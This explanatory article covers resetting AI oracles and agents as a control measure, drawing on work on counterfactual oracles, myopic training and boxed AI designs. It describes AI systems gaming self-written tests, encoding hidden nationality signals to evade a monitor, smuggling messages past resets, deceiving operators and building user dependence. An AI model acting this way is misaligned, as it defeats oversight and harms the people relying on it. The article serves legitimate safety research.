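# Resetting AI systems between episodes, and why autonomous agents are harder to reset

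## Oracles, autonomous agents and what a reset clears

Resetting an AI system means returning it to a fixed earlier state, erasing everything it has learned since. Opening a new chat window is a rough, everyday version of this. Researchers studying how to control very capable AI proposed resets as a safety measure for systems that only answer questions, since an operator can wipe such a system after each answer and lose little of use. Many AI systems now work on a task for hours, keeping notes, editing files and sending messages, and a wipe removes things they need for the work. Stuart Armstrong (2016), replying to a reader of *JFK was not assassinated*, his essay on AI systems that hold impossible beliefs, wrote that people can reset a question-answering system once it has sent out its message, but for autonomous AIs "this is more tricky".

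### Answering and acting

An *oracle* is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined how people might use and control one far more intelligent than themselves. In that literature, the oracle runs on a sealed computer and exchanges text with its users. A chatbot without tools is the everyday counterpart. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, suggest that generative models, the kind behind today's chatbots, can count as a type of oracle. An answer can change what its reader does, so restricting an AI to answers limits it less than it seems to. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release the oracle.

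An *autonomous agent* takes a sequence of actions in the world towards a goal, without a person approving each one. Claude Code, the programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can work this way. A programmer describes a bug, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands, looks at the errors and tries again. Du (2026), in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, argues that such agents differ from a plain chatbot partly because of bigger models and partly because they are expected to learn from experience. The same model can serve in both roles. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes Claude models as available both through an interface for direct prompting and as a ready-made agent for long tasks. Whether a system is an oracle or an agent therefore depends largely on the software around the model and what that software lets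 it do.

An *episode* is a bounded period of operation over which the AI receives a score and after which people can clear its state. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simplest model, a person asks a question, the oracle picks one output, and the episode ends. An episode can also continue after the answer. If the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week, the episode stays open until the week has passed and the answer can be scored.

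### Four places where the past can survive

An AI's *persistent state* is whatever it carries from one step or session to the next. Researchers on language models usually classify it by where it is stored. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes the model's weights, its context window and external storage. *Learning to Remember* (2026) groups the weights with the temporary values a model computes as it reads, and separates both from external stores. For studying resets, it is more useful to classify state by what an operator would have to wipe, which gives four places: the running context, stored memory, the weights and the outside world.

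The running context is the text the model works from at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools. The temporary values belong here too, because they are lost when the text is cleared. The model does not store this text between calls. Anthropic describes its standard interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request, and it may include replies the model never gave. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

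Long conversations outgrow the context, so software often *compacts* them, replacing the text with a summary. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, built a compactor, set it to run after a single message and asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent said it had not. It could describe the summary in its context accurately, but said it was a briefing the system provides at the start of a conversation. Once Waites added a line with the number of compactions so far, the same model answered correctly. The agent failed at first because the text that reaches the model after a compaction contains no record of the change. This was one informal trial, but that reason applies generally. The model's own account is therefore unreliable, and people have to check the operator's logs to find out what was removed.

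Stored memory is notes and records kept outside the model and loaded into its context later. According to Anthropic's documentation, every Claude Code session starts with a fresh context, and the software then loads instruction files written by people and notes the agent wrote in earlier sessions. ChatGPT also saves memories, and according to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove a fact, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps for other copies.

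The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to text. They ordinarily stay fixed while the model answers. A conversation can still affect them later, because OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user switches this off. Some systems also learn from their scores during use. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to forecast the profits of fictional companies. Its forecasts improved over many episodes because the weights carried over from each episode to the next. Restoring the weights after every episode would have prevented it from learning.

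The fourth place is the outside world, which is the easiest to forget because it is not part of the AI. An agent leaves behind edited files, sent emails and running programs, while an oracle leaves answers that people remember. If an answer moves a share price, the new price will be in the data given to the next version of the oracle, even if its operators wiped the last version completely.

Du's notation makes the division precise. Write M(t) for the agent's memory at step t. The memory at the next step is

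M(t+1) = U(M(t), x(t), a(t), o(t), r(t)),

where x is the input, a the action the agent took, o the feedback from its environment, r any reward, and U the procedure that writes and tidies the memory. Clearing the context and the stored memory sets M back to its starting value M(0). The weights are not part of M. They belong to the rule by which the agent picks its action. And the next input x comes from a world that the earlier actions have already changed.

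### What a reset clears, and what it is not

A full reset of an oracle clears the context, restores the stored memory to its starting version, and undoes any later changes to the weights, leaving traces only in the outside world. An ordinary new chat clears the context but leaves the stored memory in place.

ChatGPT's temporary chats offer settings between a clean start and full memory. OpenAI's help article *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes an unpersonalized mode that uses no memories, custom instructions or plugins, and a personalized mode that can use all of them. Neither creates new memories, and OpenAI does not train on either unless the user saves the chat. The personalized mode is recent. In an earlier announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised that temporary chats would not use memory. Zahn (2026) reported the change in the article *ChatGPT* at the end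 of August 2026. Even the unpersonalized mode is not a completely clean start, because ChatGPT may still draw on limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI may also keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days, but that copy does not count as persistent state here unless something feeds it back to the model.

Several other operations resemble a reset and differ from it in what they touch.

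| Operation | Running context | Stored memory | Weights | Outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset of an oracle | Cleared | Back to the starting version | Back to the starting version, if they had changed | Unchanged |
| New chat with memory switched on | Cleared | Kept | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Shutdown | Lost, unless someone saved it | Kept | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Retraining | Not its target | Kept | Changed by further training | Unchanged |
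| Unlearning | Not its target | Kept | Changed to remove chosen knowledge | Unchanged |
| Rollback | Back to a chosen point, if someone saved it | Back to a chosen point, if someone saved it | Normally unchanged | Restored where a backup exists |

Shutting down a system doesn't necessarily erase anything, so a machine that saved its state can resume where it left off. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, the operators terminate one oracle and start another for the next question, which counts as a reset because the new oracle starts fresh. Unlearning requires operators to identify the knowledge they want gone and remove it without damaging the rest. A reset restores a copy from before the learning took place, so nobody has to know what the AI learned or where it stored it.

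A rollback can also undo changes to the systems an AI acted on, but only changes that the backups cover. Claude Code lets the user restore the code alone or together with the conversation. It backs up a file before the agent changes it with its editing tools, and each user prompt creates a restore point for the files. Restoring generally does not undo changes that shell commands made to files, and Anthropic warns that it normally misses edits from other sessions running at the same time.

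### What counts as a belief

A *belief*, in the sense that matters here, is a probability that the AI assigns to a claim. For an ideal reasoner, Bayes' rule fixes how that probability changes when evidence E bears on a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

If the reasoner starts with a probability of 1% for H and then sees evidence that is nine times as likely if H is true as if it is false, the probability rises to about 8%. Ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength would raise even a one-in-a-billion hypothesis above 50%. No amount of evidence can change a probability of 0, because the rule multiplies by P(H) every time, and a probability of 1 is equally fixed. A probability at 0 or 1, or so close that ordinary evidence does not move it, is an *extreme belief*. Armstrong's essay is about reasoners that can change their minds only by Bayesian updating.

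The rule also shows what a reset does to a Bayesian reasoner. A reset removes the evidence and restores the starting probabilities, or *priors*. It therefore undoes any belief the reasoner formed along the way, true or false, but keeps any belief its designers built in. Armstrong's own use of resets depends on this. His oracle treats it as impossible that anyone will read its answer, so once someone has read it, the oracle is left "believing an impossible thing", as *JFK was not assassinated* puts it. The reset removes the experience that contradicts this assumption, so the oracle starts the next question with the same false belief, as its designers intend.

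Researchers infer a language model's beliefs from its outputs because the model has no list of probabilities to look up. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use two measures in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. The *stated belief* is the answer the model gives when asked for its position. The *behaviour* is the action it chooses when each available action implies a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. They ask the model each question, let it debate or read, and then ask again. A belief shift is the change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where y is the answer, x the question, c the accumulated context and ∅ an empty context.

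The two measures do not always agree. After GPT-5 had researched political topics online, its stated positions had shifted by 1.7% and its behaviour by 9.9%. Part of the gap may come from the judging, since another model decided which position each action reflected. But Geng and colleagues treat belief and behaviour as correlated, not interchangeable, and add that a model's internal belief may match neither its statements nor its actions. Anyone checking whether a reset has cleared a belief should therefore look at both what the model says and what it does.

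The empty context in their definition is also the state a reset returns the model to. If the weights have not changed and no stored note comes back in, emptying the context removes the whole shift. This leaves p(y | x, ∅), the belief that training put into the weights. If that belief is false, it will be there again at the start of every session.

### Ord's proposal

Armstrong and colleagues (2012) credit the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord with the idea of resetting an oracle after every answer. Under his proposal, the oracle itself keeps nothing from one question to the next. If a later question depends on earlier answers, the operators add those answers to the oracle's database before asking it. This still allows continuity, but people decide which parts of the past the oracle sees.

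Anthropic's stateless interface has much the same structure, although its purpose is convenience for developers. The model retains nothing, and a program outside it selects the history. The resemblance also shows a limit of the proposal, because an answer added to the database comes back as data, along with any error or manipulation in it. The reset protects against a wrong or manipulative answer only if somebody examines it before adding it.

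In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong treats resets as a way to control what an oracle can know. He puts limiting the oracle's output first, followed by resetting it, running it inside layers of simulated computers, and restricting its input. He claims only that resetting "prevents certain types of long term plans from emerging". The paper also mentions reloading as a source of an AI's power, since its owners could save it at its most motivated and restore that version whenever its performance began to decline.

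### Clearing beliefs and removing incentives

Armstrong had two different uses for a reset. In the 2012 work he worried about a plan that runs across many answers, and in the 2016 essay about a belief that no longer fits the facts. Clearing beliefs depends on what information remains in the system, while removing incentives depends on whether the system's goal includes anything after the present answer.

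An AI system can be kept from planning across episodes without being kept from accumulating mistakes, and vice versa. Under what Armstrong and O'Rourke call an *episodic* reward, an oracle is rewarded only for the score of its next output, not for the state of the world after many questions. It therefore has no reason to build towards a later answer, even if its operators never wipe it. But its memory may still fill up with mistakes that every answer will draw on. GPT-5's shifts during research were of this kind, since nobody was rewarding the model for changing its position.

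Suppose an oracle's operators wipe it completely after each answer, but its goal concerns the world a year from now. It starts each question with no memory of the last one, and so with no false beliefs left over from it. But it still has a reason to choose an answer that will help later copies of itself achieve that goal, and it can work out that those copies will exist without any memory of them.

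## How resetting after each answer changes an oracle's incentives

When Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended resets in 2012, they gave two arguments, and both depend on what the oracle cares about.

An oracle that values its own continued existence and wants people to release it might need fifty conversations to persuade them, gaining a little more trust in each. If the operators restore the starting version after the first answer, the version that made this plan is gone before the second question arrives, and its replacement has no record of the plan. The first version would gain nothing from a release at the fiftieth conversation, so it has no reason to start working toward one.

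The other argument is that resetting removes a reason for an oracle to acquire resources. An oracle working on a hard mathematical question could do better with more computers, so it might use its answers to later questions to persuade people to buy them. But the computers would help only if the oracle could return to the mathematical question, which it no longer remembers after a reset.

Armstrong and his co-authors also pointed out that a reset is useless if the oracle values any successor similar to it, as it would if it had a goal for next year. Such an oracle may not need to leave its successor a message, since it can often predict what a copy of itself would do in a given situation. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, considered a hostile oracle that can only answer yes or no before each reset. He concluded that it might in principle still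 smuggle out a dangerous message, though it remains unclear whether it could in practice.

### Forgetting and short-sighted scoring

Armstrong's later designs rely more on an episodic reward than on forgetting. One objection is that this assumes the AI will behave well. Armstrong replies that people give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can write one that ignores everything after the episode, and they can also train the oracle in episodes if it needs training.

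That reply works for an oracle that maximises exactly the reward its designers wrote down. A trained system is less certain, because what it learns to do depends on the training procedure as well as on the reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with some very small learners. In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, for these rewards:

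| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by half a point in the present round and lowers it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the present reward, so it should have learned to defect.

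Simple learners did defect. But when the researchers added population-based training, learners in large populations often learned to cooperate. This outer layer of selection runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still adjusted only to its present reward, but those that happened to cooperate had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so they had better scores when the outer layer compared them.

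Krueger and colleagues also saw cooperation without an outer layer when they tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. They again told the agent to ignore future rewards, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly experienced cooperating just after it had cooperated, when the reward is 0, and defecting just after it had defected, when the reward is −1/2. Cooperating therefore did not appear to lower its reward.

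These agents could not see their previous move and had no context to clear. What they had learned was in their parameters. Something similar could happen if developers score each of an oracle's answers separately and reset the oracle after each one, but then decide which version to keep by comparing a few months of results. They would tend to keep versions whose early answers happened to make the later questions easier.

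As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner benefits from its actions. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of the simple learners, although it still reached up to 20% with ten learners and the most frequent selection. Context swapping did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had produced faster changes in which users stayed and what they liked. This is early work on toy systems, and the agent's policy in the dilemma was a single adjustable number, but it shows that a short-sighted reward can produce behaviour that serves later rounds.

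### Short-sighted training of language models

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested short-sighted training on language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its actions. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. The short-sighted method sets γ to 0. Since this alone would leave the model with no reason to do anything useful for later, an overseer adds a second reward for how helpful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer has to judge this in advance, without seeing how things turn out.

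One of their experiments comes close to a reset. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to decide on invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote the application, leaving the nationality out, and then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In effect, the researchers cleared the context halfway through and kept only a summary. They also designed the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A model that conveyed the nationality through the rewritten text would therefore score better.

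The model trained in the ordinary way conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. A second model monitored the summaries for mentions of nationality, but its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary praised a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with the same figures, it warned that there was hardly any disposable income. Changing the nationality while keeping the rest of the application and its correct decision sharply reduced the model's performance. The same change made no difference to the short-sighted model, which reached roughly the best score possible without the nationality. Each method had five training runs.

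Clearing the context didn't change the ordinary model's incentive, because training rewarded the first step for what the second step achieved. The short-sighted model's context was also cleared, and it received the same rewards at each step, but it had no reason to pass information to the second step. It is less clear how much the ordinary model was trying to evade the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, but the model still kept them out of the summary. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

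In a second experiment, the model had some control over its own marking because it wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model checked that the tests were correct, but nobody scored how much of the problem they covered. Over ten runs, the model with ordinary training wrote correct but trivially easy tests, then wrote code that passed them but did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The short-sighted model earned less reward during training but wrote better code.

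The protection depends on how the overseer determines approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision after reading it. The hidden signals returned, because the model being trained was now rewarded for the copy's next step instead of its own. An oracle's operators would face the same problem if they scored a forecast by what happened after people read it. The reward would arrive within the same episode but would still depend on the oracle's influence over the world.

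Short-sighted training also doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step, for example by telling the overseer what the overseer wants to hear. It reduces performance too, because the model will not learn good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues considered this training unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. They added that a model may still pursue long plans for other reasons, such as a character its developers have given it.

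### Boxed Myopic AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a mathematical design for a system called Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI, which uses an extreme form of episodic scoring. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the room's only door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps count as zero reward. The operator can then leave, and the next episode starts only when an operator is inside again with the door locked.

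BoMAI keeps its memories. It carries its whole history from one episode to the next and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about how the world responds to its actions, which makes it nearly the reverse of Ord's proposal. At the start of an episode it takes the *world-model*, or hypothesis about how the world works, that it currently finds most probable. It then chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

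r(1) + r(2) + … + r(m),

where m is the number of steps in the episode. Rewards from later episodes do not appear in the sum. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, which lets BoMAI learn from a person without trying dangerous experiments of its own. These become rarer as it has less to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses it considers.

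Suppose BoMAI works out that it could get the maximum reward if the operator hired someone to break in and take over the computer. The operator would have to leave the room to arrange this, and by then the episode would be over and its rewards fixed, so the break-in couldn't increase them. The same applies to any other plan that works through the outside world, even if BoMAI can work out exactly how to carry it out.

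This reasoning assumes that BoMAI has learned an accurate model of its situation from experience. One hypothesis is that its reward is the number the operator types, and another is that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything BoMAI has observed, but under the second, the break-in looks worthwhile again.

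Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the prior of each of BoMAI's world-models proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model may use to work out what happens during an episode. Its memory use between episodes is not limited. A world-model in which an episode's rewards depend on outside events has to keep track of those events before the episode ends, which should take extra memory. With β at 0.1, ten extra cells of memory would make the model ten billion times less probable at the start.

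A world-model is *benign* if the rewards it predicts in an episode do not depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode caused. By BoMAI's safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign world-models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. An AI that plans with such a model has no reason to seek power outside the room.

The theorem needs some strong assumptions. At least one world-model that BoMAI considers must be exactly right, and the simplest way to guarantee this is to include every computable one, which no real computer could handle. Every harmful world-model that is accurate enough must also need more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues argue for this mainly by intuition. Their evidence is that among the better agents on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory, which is thin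 support for a claim about models of the whole world. The room must also not leak, and nobody may interfere with the computer. The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes it takes before BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it could form detailed plans about the outside, but they say this argument is informal.

A more practical objection is that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and being correct helps it only as far as the operator can judge the answer before leaving the room. If an operator enters their symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, BoMAI gets more reward by answering no, even when the true answer is yes, because a yes would make them leave and end its rewards. Operators also cannot judge a forecast of next week's share price, because they cannot wait in the room for a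 week to see whether it is right.

Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI might deceive its operator, but they regard this as a failure that people can survive and learn from. If a proposal turns out to be wrong, the operators return knowing more. They can ask for a new proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next. This should help in fields where people can test ideas outside the room. But the counterargument and any reply to it are also attempts to convince the operator, so a team could need many episodes to reach a conclusion it can trust. Operators also remember what they heard after they leave the room. BoMAI has no reason to aim at effects outside it, but an idea that it made very persuasive to earn a high mark could still spread through the operators.

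### When it pays to build reliance

Resetting an oracle doesn't change its user, so the user's trust in it remains. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an oracle that earns approval for each message and can use its messages to make a person depend on it more. The paper calculates how short a session must be before increasing this dependence stops being worthwhile for the oracle.

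The main quantity is ε, the fraction of the time that a person does what the oracle advises. The rest of the time, the person does what they would have done without it. From one round to the next, ε changes like this:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) ε(t) + η (1 − ε(t)).

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε(t) slows the growth of reliance as the person follows more of the advice. The oracle can send a plain answer, which builds no reliance and earns the most approval for its content, or a flattering or habit-forming message, which builds reliance but earns c less because it is slightly less useful. Reliance adds α × ε to the approval in every round, since a person who defers to the oracle questions its answers less and rates them higher.

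Building reliance is therefore an investment. In Oberman's example, c is 0.1, η is 0.01, α is 1 and reliance does not fade during a session. The person starts out ignoring the oracle. One reliance-building message in the first round costs 0.1 of approval and returns 0.01 in each later round. The oracle discounts the future at 0.95 per round, so approval in the next round counts 95% as much as approval now. Over a session of τ rounds, the return is

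0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(τ−1)).

| Rounds before the reset | Return on one message in the first round | Return minus the cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | −0.091 |
| 10 | 0.070 | −0.030 |
| 15 | 0.097 | −0.003 |
| 16 | 0.102 | +0.002 |
| 30 | 0.147 | +0.047 |
| No reset | 0.190 | +0.090 |

In a session of 15 rounds, a message that builds reliance gains the oracle slightly less approval than it loses, even when sent in the first round. Sending it later leaves fewer rounds to make up the loss, so an oracle that maximises approval gives only plain answers. In a session of 16 rounds, the oracle gets more approval by starting with the message.

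The general threshold follows from setting the return equal to the cost. Write γ for the discount factor and define

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ).

Building reliance then pays if the session is longer than

τ* = 1 + ln(ε̂) / ln(γ).

In the example, ε̂ is about 0.474 and τ* is about 15.6. ε̂ is also the level of reliance at which an oracle with no resets would stop investing, because too little of the person's behaviour would be left to influence. By Oberman's formulas, an oracle in this example that was never reset would spend its first 64 rounds building reliance, and the person would end up following its advice about 47% of the time. If γ is below about 0.909, the formula for τ* no longer applies, because the oracle discounts future rewards too heavily to gain from investing, however long the session.

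The figure of 15 rounds depends heavily on how fast people come to rely on the oracle. If each message built reliance ten times as fast, with η at 0.1, the threshold would fall to just over two rounds, so even a three-round session would be too long. At half the original speed, building reliance would never be worthwhile for the oracle, however long the session. Oberman chose his numbers to illustrate the mathematics and did not measure them on real users, so an operator could not take a safe session length from the example. The model does give a reason to expect that a safe length exists and that it is shorter for more persuasive systems.

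His reset returns ε, which describes the person, to a fixed value, and an operator can't do that just by wiping a computer. Wiping the oracle may lower a person's reliance somewhat, for example if they valued being remembered, but somebody who trusted it yesterday will probably trust it again today. If trust carries over and the oracle's reward also counts later sessions, its investment in that trust keeps raising its reward after the wipe. If the reward stops at the end of the session, the same 15-round limit applies even though the person remembers everything. A short session therefore works only if the person's reliance returns to its starting point or the oracle's reward doesn't depend on the next session.

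Oberman proves that a reset does not limit how much influence an oracle can gain within a session. Reliance can reach

1 − (1 − η)^(τ−1) × (1 − ε₀),

where ε₀ is its level just after the reset. Over 15 rounds of the example it could rise from 0 to 13%. Someone who already followed half of the advice could end up following 57% of it, and with η at 0.1, a new user could go from 0 to 77%. Below the threshold, an oracle that maximises approval has no reason to push reliance that high. An oracle with some other goal might, and so might one that is simply charming.

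An operator could limit influence directly instead, with a *cap* that keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. A check when the system is launched does not do this. It may find that people ignore the oracle, and be right, and reliance can still grow afterwards through messages that each look harmless. An enforced cap does give a guarantee. If a person's actions are worth at most 1 per round, the cap limits the value they can no longer be sure of securing to

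cap / (1 − γ)².

With γ at 0.95, the maximum possible total is 20. A cap of 1% limits the loss to 4, a fifth of that total. A cap of 5% limits it to 20, the entire total, and so offers no protection. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the cap is very strict or the future counts for little.

Oberman proves that neither a cap nor a reset can replace the other. Under a cap, an oracle in a long relationship still gains by sending a reliance-building message, as long as the cap allows at least one such message to have its full effect. In the example, that means a cap of 1% or more. A reset at 15 rounds removes the incentive to send these messages, but it sets no useful limit on influence if the oracle builds it anyway. It is also unclear who would enforce a cap on how much people listen, and Oberman notes that any institution that tried would consist of people who use such systems themselves.

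Neither measure reverses what people have already done on the oracle's advice. Oberman shows this with a world that has one good state and one bad state, where nobody can leave the bad one. The oracle recommends the bad state in every round. Under a cap of 5%, the person stays in the good state with probability 0.95 per round, so the chance of ending up in the bad state within 50 rounds is 92%. Resets do no better, since the chance is already about 65% after one session if reliance starts at zero and grows as slowly as in the 15-round example. Real decisions are rarely this final, but some come close, such as selling a house or having an operation.

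In this deliberately simple model, a person either follows the oracle's advice or ignores it, and never uses it to work out a better plan. The model also leaves out the possibility that the oracle changes what the person wants. Oberman adds that people who rely on an assistant for long enough can lose the skill it replaced, which neither caps nor resets would prevent. For example, a driver who has followed spoken directions for a year may no longer know the route without them.

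## Oracles made to act as if nobody will read their answers

Even an oracle that cares only about the score of its present answer can have a reason to influence people. If the score measures accuracy, the oracle can raise it by forecasting well or by giving an answer that makes itself come true. Rubi and Johannes describe a trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, which moves the price as predicted. Either forecast would be accurate, so the oracle can pick the future that is easier to predict. With a very capable system this could be dangerous, since the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead or under the control of a hostile AI.

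Armstrong's solution is an oracle that chooses each answer as if nobody will read it. This gives the oracle no reason to manipulate its readers, even though people do read most of its answers.

### A forecast that breaks a bank

Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a bank will fail this month. It can answer only "will survive" or "will fail", and it gets one point for a correct answer. If the bank's depositors read "will survive" or read no forecast, the bank fails with probability 0.05. If they read "will fail", they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.98.

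| Answer | Chance of being right if people read it | Chance of being right if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| "Will survive" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Will fail" | 0.98 | 0.05 |

An ordinary oracle, whose answers people always read, predicts that the bank will fail. It gains 0.03 points on average, and a bank that was probably sound almost certainly collapses.

Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this with the *counterfactual oracle*. After the oracle has chosen its answer, a random device occasionally triggers an *erasure event*, which hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then scores the hidden answer at the end of the month. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero, and people read its answer only after the operators have shut it down.

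If q is the chance of an erasure, the oracle's expected reward is q × 0.95 for "will survive" and q × 0.05 for "will fail". The first is 19 times the second for any q above zero, so the oracle says "will survive" whether the device erases half of its answers or one in a million. When q is 1%, people read 99 of every 100 answers, but the oracle chooses every answer to maximize its reward in the case where that answer is erased.

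Hiding some answers would not be enough if the oracle also earned points for the answers people read. With q at 1%, "will fail" would be right about 97% of the time and would still score higher than "will survive". The operators would have to erase more than 3.2% of the answers to change the oracle's choice, and this threshold would differ for every question. If the oracle earns no points for answers that people read, the erasure rate doesn't affect its choice.

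The same argument works for numerical forecasts. Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, and I(E) a marker that equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I(E) × S(F, o),

where S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², has this property. The expected reward is

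P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E].

The oracle cannot change P(E), and its answer cannot affect F when nobody sees it. Its best answer is therefore E(F | E), the value it expects if its answer stays hidden. In the bank example, let F be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The expected score after an erasure is −0.05(1 − o)² − 0.95o², which is highest at o = 0.05, so the oracle reports a 5% chance of failure. It cannot raise its score by writing a message that persuades readers to release it, because such a message works only if somebody reads it.

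### What the answers are good for

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which can differ from what happens once people do. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with fictional companies, a company's profit after a published forecast was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the trained oracle predicts 6, but the company makes 7.8 after people read the forecast. The oracle's error on hidden answers fell to zero during training, but its error on published answers did not. An oracle designed to be accurate after publication would predict 10.5, and the company would then make 10.5.

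This difference is an advantage for warnings. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because somebody acted on them. An oracle that acts as if nobody will read its answer can forecast a flood without accounting for the evacuation its forecast will cause.

The automated system must also be able to score the hidden answers. If doctors ask whether a new treatment works, somebody must test the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has seen the oracle's answer. Otherwise the oracle has no incentive to answer that question well. Operators can reduce the number of separate episodes by asking the oracle several questions at once, with a single erasure covering all of them, and adding up the scores.

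Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design as ordinary machine learning. The erased answers are the training examples, and the system keeps learning from them for as long as it is in use. The device picks them only after the oracle has answered, so they are a random sample of the questions people ask. If the oracle cannot predict which answers the device will pick, it cannot behave well in training and differently in use. Learning is slow because, with q at 1%, operators get one training example from every hundred questions, and in the bank's case they wait a month for it.

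Dai at first thought that an oracle trained this way could not cheat, because during training its output goes only to a simple program that compares it with the true outcome. The researcher Alex Turner objected that this program runs on a physical machine, which a capable oracle might find a way to influence. Another researcher, Paul Christiano, replied that standard training would not push a model towards hacking the program. But a model that tries to be accurate and one that tries to get a good score from the program behave identically until one of them has a chance to tamper, so training may not distinguish between them. Dai then noticed that even a model that tries to be accurate could reduce its error by changing the recorded outcome. The operators would need an oracle that acts as if it could not affect that record, which Dai considered a rather unnatural kind of agent for training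 to produce.

The oracle may also predict that an outsider, such as a hostile government or another AI, will one day control its training signal. An answer that pleases this future controller would then earn the best score, even after an erasure.

### Disbelief through probabilities and through rewards

The counterfactual oracle can know that people will read 99% of its answers, but it acts as if nobody will, because its reward leaves out the answers people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this *effective disbelief*. A designer could instead try to get the same behaviour from real disbelief, by giving the oracle a prior probability of zero that anyone will read its answer. A companion paper by Armstrong and O'Rourke, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), proves when effective disbelief matches real disbelief.

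They illustrate it with a coin. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that knows the coin is fair but gets the same fixed reward whenever it lands heads, because the bet makes a difference only when it lands tails. In general, let Z be the event the agent should disregard, c the fixed reward it gets if Z happens, and V the reward it would expect from a plan if Z were impossible. The plan's expected reward is

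P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × V.

Only V depends on the plan, so the agent ranks its plans exactly as it would if it believed Z could not happen. For the counterfactual oracle, Z is the event that no erasure occurs, and c is zero.

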